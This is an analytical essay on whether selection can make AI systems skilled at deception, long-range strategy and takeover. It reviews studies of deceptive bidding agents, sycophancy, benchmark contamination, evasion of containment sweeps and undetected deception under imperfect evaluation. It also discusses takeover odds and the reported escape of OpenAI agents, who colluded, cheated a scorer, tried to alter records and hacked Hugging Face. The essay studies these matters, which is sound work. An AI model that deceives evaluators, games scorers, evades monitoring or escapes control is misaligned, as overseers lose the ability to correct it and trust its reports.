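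Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered five kinds of content, two models and two training methods. The two exceptions were both disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent after the second kind of training even though the posts became slightly more popular. So posts can become more popular without containing more invented facts, and the link between popularity and disinformation can differ between models that face the same audience.

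Most of the harmful content was also rare in absolute terms. El and Zou describe Qwen's change as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, but more than 95 per cent of its posts still contained none. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least in sales, where they preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied agents that bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. A client saw only the bidders' claims about themselves, while an auditor knew what they could do. After a session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent.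 All six models in the study changed in the same direction.

Even before the revision, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of the agents' sessions. When the researchers asked agents to reflect on how to win honestly, some won very often, but the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from two of them than from agents without this guidance.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that once most members of a population use it, a rare alternative can't spread. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it gave each agent a single revision and had no population in which honest bidders could compete against deceivers over time. The client, played by GPT-4o, also had no way to remember a bidder who had let it down. A real client finds out within months whether a supplier can do the work, and can warn others. Reputation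 would protect buyers less against false claims about long-range skill, since they might not discover the truth while the supplier was still in business.

### Why people choose flattery

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three chatbots. One supported their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The participants didn't know which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

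The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations about personal matters with one kind of chatbot, while a control group had none. They often discussed doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one found their conversations more helpful but became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

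The difference is small, and three weeks is a short time. But if the effect is real, flattery is hard to select against. People enjoy the conversation right away and later feel a little let down by their friends. Since they don't blame the chatbot, they have no reason to rate it lower or replace it.

If flattery always attracted users, models should have grown steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending the 54 models the same opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Every model gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. This tendency has increased only slightly since 2024, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

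Their experiment also suggests a limit to how much flattery people want. The ordinary chatbots were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's inclination. The researchers told a second version to flatter more, which increased the gap to 59 points. People found this version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this last difference is only weakly significant.

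The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery, especially when they discuss their own lives, and today's models may already supply it. If so, users' choices would keep flattery near its present level rather than increase it indefinitely. But developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which could make all the models similarly flattering before any customer chose between them.

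Some flattery also did less damage than experts feared. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent expected AI advice to push people further towards their first inclination. On average, the ordinary chatbots had the opposite effect, apparently because they also supplied useful information. People who used them did better on tasks with a correct answer. However, the experiment was online and involved short decisions, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may matter more when people's identity or pride is at stake.

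User ratings can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI explained that, among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the company relied on a small trial that suggested users liked it.

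Public ridicule and alarm, rather than a loss of customers, persuaded OpenAI to remove this model. That could happen quickly because anyone could see the fault in a single conversation, whereas nobody could have seen a small effect on users' friendships that way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing the older model, and the company soon restored it for paying customers in response.

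### Benchmarks as a substitute for results

Businesses that buy AI models can't wait years to see which gives the best long-range advice, so they often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, became a poor proxy for coding skill. It measures how many real software problems a model can fix, and developers competed for the highest score. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59 per cent of the 138, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. When several models score close to the top, such faults can decide which one appears best. Buyers who chose a model by its score would have selected partly for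 familiarity with the test.

Repairing software also gives quick feedback. Allen and McDonald (2026) tested something closer to strategy in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* by having 34 models play a business simulation from management courses. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years and divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one that may take years to pay off. The researchers renamed the company and its products so that models would not recognise the exercise and recall a published solution. They scored each run by weighting total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology equally.

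Scores rose from the early models until the first half of 2025, when several models beat the average of 249 business students. Leading models from later in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below both the students and those earlier models, although they did better on science tests. The later models made good profits but spent little on the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 wrote that it was pausing this research because of its "long lead times".

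Among these newer models, higher science scores went with lower strategy scores, so buyers who selected for the first would have unknowingly selected against the second. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers defined success. They didn't tell the models what to maximise, and on profit alone the newer ones did well. When told to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while some of the earlier models overspent and did much worse. The students also had an advantage, because they had learned in their course to expect this kind of choice. All the models are now at least several months old, so we can't tell from the study how today's best ones would do.

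*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a newer test, shows improvement. It gave 16 models $1 million each to run a simulated software company for 500 days. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to infer customer satisfaction from sales records and complaints. The effects of mistakes often showed up weeks later, when customers left.

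Each model had three attempts, and only three models finished their best attempt with more money than they started with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The best results of their immediate predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were about $33,000 and $71,000. Skill at this simulation therefore rose quickly from one model to the next, perhaps because it depends on general abilities, such as programming and data analysis, that developers and buyers already reward.

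A simple program with fixed rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any model did. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for its rules and reported the best result. Planning far ahead may not have been the models' main weakness. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still ended with less money than it started with, although a new company may need more than 50 days to recover its early spending.

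Three attempts are also too few to rank models reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both at around day 190, and Claude Fable 5 in one of its three. If two models both have a 50 per cent chance of bankruptcy in each run, then half the time one will fail in most of its three runs while the other survives most of them, and a buyer may conclude that the second is better.

Unlike a real company, though, a simulated one can start again. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in computing fees, so a large firm could afford a hundred runs, which would provide 137 years of simulated experience for under $30,000. That would let buyers see some long-horizon skills for the first time. Neither study tested how well success in the simulation predicts success in a real business. Developers could also train their models on a popular simulation, which would make its scores less informative,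 as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Results from a real business can also mislead a buyer. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets an AI system choose its strategy. Each system predicts how its options will turn out, picks the one with the best forecast and learns only from that option's result. In time its forecasts become almost perfect for the strategies it uses, and it stops trying new ones.

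Suppose a firm's present strategy earns $10 million a year. Another would earn $15 million, but the firm's AI system estimates that it would earn only $8 million, so the system never tries it. The mistaken estimate goes uncorrected, even though every forecast that can be checked proves accurate. Managers could add a new option and force the system to start learning again, but the model implies that they won't if profits are already high enough. A competitor whose AI system made different mistakes might find the better strategy and take the firm's customers. But if the whole industry buys from the same few developers, the firm's competitors may well overlook the same option.

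## Who controls the selection of AI systems?

Selection improves only the traits that affect which AI systems get copied, and companies that buy AI models can choose only among those that developers release. Developers therefore have much influence over what AI systems become good at. In the simulated markets described earlier, the same model became accurate when errors cost money and terse when words cost money. Skill at pursuing goals decades away will spread among AI systems only if someone rewards it or if it helps the systems spread without anyone's permission, in which case the goals need not be ones that people want.

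### Competition among developers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects competition to leave developers with little real choice. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for selection: variation, heredity and differences in success. AI development meets all three because many developers make AI systems with different features, and competition affects which features become common.

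A system can be selfish in this sense without having any motives. Suppose two systems run a power grid equally well, but one is so entangled with the grid's other software that removing it would take a year. Operators will replace the less entangled system more readily, so the entangled design lasts longer, even though nobody intended this.

Animals sometimes help others because they are relatives or will return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would apply to AI systems much more capable than people. He expects companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever agents get results, and he expects competition to weaken safety measures. He accepts that coordination could prevent this, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

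### Dogs, aircraft and AI models

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too and has produced many gentle and obedient animals. They think whether selfishness spreads depends on who or what decides which members reproduce, which the conditions don't specify. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which models to build, keep and release. Developers also try to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts systems with those traits at a disadvantage.

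Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army might select the deadliest weapons, much as some breeders select aggressive dogs. The debate's focus on selfishness can obscure this, since a perfectly obedient system may do great harm on its owner's behalf.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competing companies might accidentally breed selfish systems. They reply that aircraft and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition because of regulation, legal liability and, for airlines, passengers' fear of crashes. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

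They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They don't discuss another weakness in the comparison. A plane crash is immediate, public and usually traceable, so customers and regulators can respond to it. They can't respond in the same way to bad strategic advice whose effects appear after fifteen years. AI developers, like breeders, can select only for traits they notice, and if their customers like flattery, they may produce systems that flatter.

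### Control that selects for escape

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Even very simple digital ecosystems have produced cheating and parasitism. In one, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce.

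In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes critics' main objections to comparing AI systems with domestic animals. They argue that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect their control over the animal, whereas developers select for intelligence, which may reduce their control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, whereas an agent that writes code and operates computers may be able to alter the systems people use to supervise it.

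Another objection is that many people now do the selecting. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these models and modify them to attract attention or evade filters. Boudry compares this to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops for their own purposes. He thinks such variety makes AI systems less likely to converge on selfishness. That may be true of the typical system, but one careless group could release a system that copies itself. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, at least one almost certainly would. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape human control, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately.

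Müller and his co-authors argue that imperfect attempts to contain such systems would select for the ability to evade containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are spreading on the internet, and 100 of them are unusually hard to detect. Defenders run a sweep that deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones. If both kinds multiply at the same rate between sweeps, the hard-to-detect copies make up about 93 per cent of the population after three sweeps. A weaker sweep would delete fewer copies but select less strongly for evasion, and a perfect sweep would leave no copies to evolve.

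Boudry accepts this, noting in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. But the history of computer viruses is only moderately reassuring, because human programmers wrote the viruses, most of which could not improve themselves.

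### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a shorter version of his case in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare failures. For example, if a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If customers gave that model a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

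In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. But a farmer whose new potato turned out to be poisonous lost a few plants, while a developer may have already copied a faulty model to millions of customers.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that language models only imitate the deception in their training text, and that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The second claim seems too strong, because if a developer keeps whichever model evaluators rate highest, a false answer that impresses them affects which model gets copied.

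Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider plausible. Boudry objects that excessive precaution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels.

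Both sides nevertheless agree that breeding differs fundamentally from uncontrolled evolution, that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. They mainly disagree about how close AI is to escaping human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, which would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

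### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems able to redesign themselves would plan their own evolution, so blind selection would matter even less. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that selection can still shape the outcome. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents possible programs as a tree in which each program leads to new ones and never back to an old one. In the model, programs determine what their successors are like, while people control fitness, which is how much computing power each program's successors receive.

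Suppose program A performs so well that people run three successors to it, but they run only one successor to each of its descendants. Program B and each of its descendants get two successors. A leads by three to two after one generation, but in the tenth generation it has three descendants and B has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Selection can therefore favour skill at designing good designers, whose results appear generations later, even if people reward only present performance.

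Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because every program might design a worse one. Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve past gains while other successors vary.

He then divides fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

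Here f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the locking condition holds, both approach their highest reachable values. Suppose a program can get 10 units of computing power through capability and another 2 through deception. Deceptive programs then grow 20 per cent faster per generation than equally capable programs that don't deceive, and go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 50 generations. That takes more than twelve years if a generation lasts three months, but about a year if it lasts a week.

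Evaluators can prevent deception from spreading if they catch enough deceivers. If caught deceivers earn nothing, deceivers earn less on average than honest programs once evaluators catch more than one in six. But a new variant that is caught only one time in twenty earns 11.4 units on average, which is more than honest programs earn, so it spreads. Imperfect tests are therefore enough only while no program can avoid detection often enough to earn more than the honest ones.

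Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks. This is hardest to do for long-range strategy, because nobody can score a twenty-year plan before choosing the next generation. His model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any response to what people do. Even if average fitness is high, a single program might cause a catastrophe.

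### When a developer holds a model back

Suppose a developer runs internal tests on a new model before its planned release and finds that the model doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do. If the developer shelves the model, the developer acts as a breeder, because it rejects a trait it dislikes before customers can choose the model.

Such a decision would support Boudry and Friederich against the view that competition forces companies to release whatever is most capable. But it wouldn't show that the company would catch a fault its tests missed, or that a competitor would make the same choice.

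Shelving a model with an unwanted trait does not necessarily eliminate the trait. The next model may inherit it if developers use similar data and training methods, and training that model until it passes the same tests may only teach it to behave well during tests. To select against the trait, developers have to change whatever produced it.

### Signs that control is slipping

For AI to move from breeder to ecosystem selection, systems would have to copy themselves without approval and obtain the computing power to run the copies. The copies would also have to inherit differences that affect how long they last or how fast they spread. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a further letter to PNAS, proposes checking each deployment for autonomous replication, lasting memories or code, ways of changing them, selection pressures, and access to tools such as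 browsers and cloud computers. An agent that rewrites its own instructions already has some of these, even if the underlying model never changes.

Copies must also multiply faster than people delete them. Suppose an unapproved copy makes another every ten hours on average. If people delete copies after an average of five hours, each makes only half a new copy on average, and the population dies out. If deletion takes twenty hours, each makes two, and the population grows.

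People could also lose control of selection without any AI system escaping. If agents propose their own successors and a manager approves every one, the manager has no effect on which traits spread. An auditor could check how often people reject a proposal, and whether they reject any that score well on automatic tests.

Rana and Singh want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and modified models, and to make every variant of an agent revocable. Investigators could use these records to see whether a trait that no developer had chosen was spreading. Copies running outside the records would be a more urgent warning sign, especially if each attempt to delete them left survivors that were harder to find.

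## Can selection produce competence at a decision made only once?

Selection needs repeated trials and surviving copies. Copies of an AI system that survive repeated rounds of deletion meet both conditions, so selection can make them better at hiding. A first attempt by AI systems to irreversibly take power from people would be a single trial. If it failed, people would probably delete the systems behind it, and no later system would inherit what they had done well. If it succeeded, there would be no later attempt for selection to improve.

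The first takeover attempt could still succeed, but any skill at it would have to come from something other than selection among takeovers, and a poor attempt could succeed only by luck.

### Practice on the parts

A system might learn most of the task from other work. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. Eight resemble ordinary work, and practice has given the system a 95 per cent chance at each. Two resemble nothing it has done, and its chance at each is 30 per cent. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

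0.95⁸ × 0.30² = 0.66 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. Further practice on the familiar steps hardly helps, since even perfect performance on all eight would raise the total only to 9 per cent. Doubling the chance at each unfamiliar step would raise it to 24 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how the steps are related. If the system could make two independent tries at each unfamiliar step, its overall chance of success would be 17 per cent. If both unfamiliar steps required the same judgement, so that a system that got one right would also get the other right, the chance would be 20 per cent. But opponents who noticed an early step could make every later one harder.

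### Plotters who try once

Military coups offer a human comparison. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. A failed coup often leaves its leaders dead, in prison or in exile, so most plotters try only once. Their own experience of coups therefore can't explain why about half of the attempts succeeded.

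Practice at the component skills explains some of the competence that coup plotters have. Officers spend their careers commanding soldiers and learning which colleagues they can rely on. Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups led by senior officers succeed much more often than coups from the lower ranks, although senior officers also start with more authority. Plotters can also learn from coups in other countries and imitate them.

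The success rate probably overstates how skilled plotters are. Powell and Thyne counted only open attempts, which leaves out any plotters who expected to lose and never acted. They also counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, which is too short to show much about long-range skill. Coups show that people can succeed at something they have never done before, but an AI system would not start with an officer's authority over an army, so its chances could be very different.

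### When failures teach both sides

A failed takeover could leave a record even if no copy of the system survived. Later systems might learn from news reports, stored files or research papers about the failure, so useful methods could pass between systems without any of them reproducing. But defenders could study the same record.

The outcome then depends on whether learning from failures raises the chance of success faster than new precautions lower it. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. After each failure, what later systems learn multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.2, and new precautions multiply it by 0.7. Each attempt then has 84 per cent of the previous one's chance, and the probability that at least one succeeds never exceeds about 6 per cent, however many attempts there are. If precautions instead multiply the chance by 0.9, it grows by 8 per cent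 from one attempt to the next, and the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts is 37 per cent.

So a series of failures could make AI systems better at taking power, but only if people let the series continue, and they could stop running such systems after the first serious attempt. Experience with coups suggests that people don't always respond so effectively. In 1990 John Londregan and Keith Poole found that countries that had recently had a coup were more likely to have another, even after allowing for how poor they were.

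### A hundred attempts

If enough systems try, one may succeed even when a typical attempt has almost no chance. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The best attempt can matter more than all the others together. If 99 systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is only 9 per cent. Adding one system with a 50 per cent chance raises that to 55 per cent.

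The 63 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that defences don't improve. If the systems are copies of one model and all succeed or fail together, the chance that any succeeds falls back to 1 per cent. Shared errors, which can ruin a whole industry, would protect people here. If each failure leads to precautions that cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays below 10 per cent, even after thousands of attempts.

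If one of 100 poor attempts succeeded, the winner might look like a brilliant strategist, but it would only have been lucky, like the last players in Borel's coin-tossing game. The people who had lost control would be just as badly off as if the winner had been skilled.

### What retraining leaves behind

Developers act as breeders when they retrain or discard models that misbehave, but they can remove only the misbehaviour they notice. Suppose that 90 of 100 models are safe, nine misbehave openly, and one behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. If testing removes eight of the nine that misbehave openly, the share of unsafe models falls from 10 to about 2 per cent. The population is much safer, but one of the two remaining unsafe models behaves well until it can gain power, so developers get less warning of the remaining danger.

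Retraining could also teach a model to look further ahead. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, imagined a coding model that tampers with the records showing whether its programs work. Developers discover the tampering weeks later and train the model to stop. The model may learn to leave the records alone, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that someone would eventually discover. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem with roughly the methods of the time.

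Edelman replied that companies have good reason to find the cause, because a system that deceives its owner costs the owner money. He also thought hiding every trace of tampering would be very difficult, even for a highly capable system. The commenter agreed that a fairly easy technical solution would probably spread, but expected that if a real solution was hard to find, competition would favour companies that trained away only the visible problem.

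Retraining that removes visible failures can favour patient models without teaching them the strategic skill they would need to take power. A model that conceals its aims has passed many tests of concealment, but its plan for taking power has never been tested.

### Will the first attempt come too soon?

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) expects hasty AI systems to ruin the plans of patient ones. In titotal's simulation, 1,000 AI systems secretly prepare to take over, and each needs ten years. Their estimates of this time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, and each system attacks as soon as it thinks it is ready. The most overconfident system attacks first, usually after about 3.8 years, which gives the people it attacks a warning before any well-prepared system is ready.

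With only ten systems, the most likely time for the first attack is 7.5 years. Since each system is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none of the ten moves early is 1 in 1,024. With three systems, it is 1 in 8.

titotal also simulated a series of improving systems that developers release over five years. The preparation time needed falls from ten years to one, and later systems estimate it more accurately. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker moves 7.6 years too soon. Well-prepared systems went first in a version where releases stretched over fifty years and the earliest systems needed a century. When the earliest systems needed only seventy years, the first attack was premature again.

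As titotal says, these simulations are illustrations. They also assume that systems don't allow for their own errors. A system that knew its estimate might be wrong could wait longer. But each of the 1,000 systems would have to add more than six years to its estimate for there to be an even chance that none moves early, and a developer might replace a system long before then. The risk of replacement could also lead a system to attack even though it knew it would probably lose.

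Some people doubt that there will be failed takeovers because AI systems may learn to judge their own chances before they are able to win. Taking over, deceiving people and knowing whether one would succeed are different abilities. If the ability to take over develops last, the first system to try will already have good reason to expect success. This could happen even if abilities improve gradually. Similarly, a ship's captain may see no failed mutiny before a successful one, because sailors who want to mutiny keep quiet until enough of them agree.

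The comparison with people also suggests that smaller warnings are likely, since embezzlers and fraudsters get caught long before they could take over a country. In one online debate, a participant gave a 60 per cent chance of a warning that involved major harm, but only a 20 per cent chance of a failed takeover, assuming that AI progressed steadily and that people had not yet solved the underlying problem.

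Systems get no feedback on whether they could take over, which gives some reason to doubt that selection will make them good at judging their chances. Their estimates could be too high or too low. If there are many independent systems, some will probably be overconfident. If there are only a few, or they all share one model's judgement, there may be no hasty attempt that would warn people.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any survivable disaster would therefore involve a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, developers might conclude that they needed to build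 better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that people mostly dismissed this.

They also doubt that developers could learn much from a failure. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could identify the probable causes and change the design. Six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

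But people can respond to a danger without understanding its technical cause. titotal expects repeated attacks to bring severe restrictions or a ban on advanced AI, and a ban could work even if nobody knew why the systems had attacked. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments could respond this way if politicians were ready to, but doubt that they would otherwise, because governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID, even though many experts considered a laboratory leak possible.

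### How much does long-range planning help?

If AI systems can't practise taking power, their success at it depends largely on how well general planning ability can replace practice. Barak and Edelman think such ability would give AI systems little advantage. They expect AI to excel at work that people can judge on its merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. They also point out that a system trying to take over would face people who have other AI systems as excellent engineers and advisers.

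Barak and Edelman's main argument is that beyond some horizon, extra intelligence hardly improves a forecast in business or politics. They believe these fields are like weather, where a sophisticated model can forecast tomorrow much better than a long-run average can, but has little advantage for a particular day six months away.

They also think long-range planning is hard to train directly. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 per cent of plans with 100 steps avoid dead ends, but only about 1 in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps do. A system that learned only from final results would have almost no successes to learn from.

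Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Men who became doctors, lawyers or engineers tended to score higher than those who became chief executives or politicians. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, and the data don't show this.

This is weak evidence about planning. As commenters pointed out, chief executives also need experience and several kinds of ability, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Suppose success depends equally on four unrelated traits. People in the top 0.1 per cent overall would then average only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, roughly the top 5 per cent, even though each trait matters as much as the others. Comparisons between people are also weak evidence about an AI system whose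 abilities lie far outside the human range.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used the same kind of Swedish data in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of men on a combination of cognitive ability, other personal qualities and height. But these traits were only weakly related to pay and company size. Intelligence seems to help people become chief executives but to explain little of the difference between them.

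Other commenters questioned the comparison with weather. Technology and wealth have accumulated for centuries, so a planner may be able to gain resources over decades without predicting individual events. Barak answered that simple rules capture such trends about as well as complicated ones do. In the simulated software company described earlier, a program with fixed rules did better than every AI model, which slightly supports his answer, though the comparison favoured the program.

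A more serious objection is that an AI system might not need a long plan. It could take a series of short steps in which it had a large advantage, and respond to events as they happened. Poor long-range forecasting would not protect people in that case. Barak and Edelman rely on people having strong AI tools of their own, but if many AI systems had unwanted goals, some of those tools might help the attacker.

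### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

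OpenAI had unknowingly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how an automatic scorer would judge their work.

The incident shows how much agents can achieve by combining practised skills. An agent that tries to get past a computer's defences soon learns whether it has succeeded, so it can make many small corrections. Agents also divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information.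 Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. However, cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that agents based on a different model later appear to have found an earlier group's messages and completed a project on which that group had failed. This is a form of heredity that doesn't need copies of the original agents to survive. It also shows how agents can split a large task into many small trials and keep a shared record of what worked. That helps with any part of a takeover that systems can test separately, but not with parts that they can't test without alerting people or whose results take years to appear.

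The agents were much worse at judging their overall situation. According to Cotra, they found a way to cheat within four hours that would have worked on every task. They then spent days trying to hide it from a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform. They had read about the check in a research paper and assumed it applied to them. They were too cautious about the scorer, whereas titotal's simulations showed overconfidence. Yet they also attacked an outside company and left thousands of messages that investigators could read.

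These mistakes don't show that the agents would be bad at taking power, because they weren't trying to take it. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent was exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. Agents that set out to deceive people might have left much less evidence.

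Cotra has written that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She pointed to the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their cheating. Those are real advances, but they don't measure how much of the remaining task is unfamiliar. In the ten-step example, a system can do eight steps almost perfectly and still have a 6 per cent chance of success.

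As a warning, the incident supports parts of both titotal's case and Yudkowsky and Soares's, because smaller failures came before it but did not alarm people enough to prevent it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

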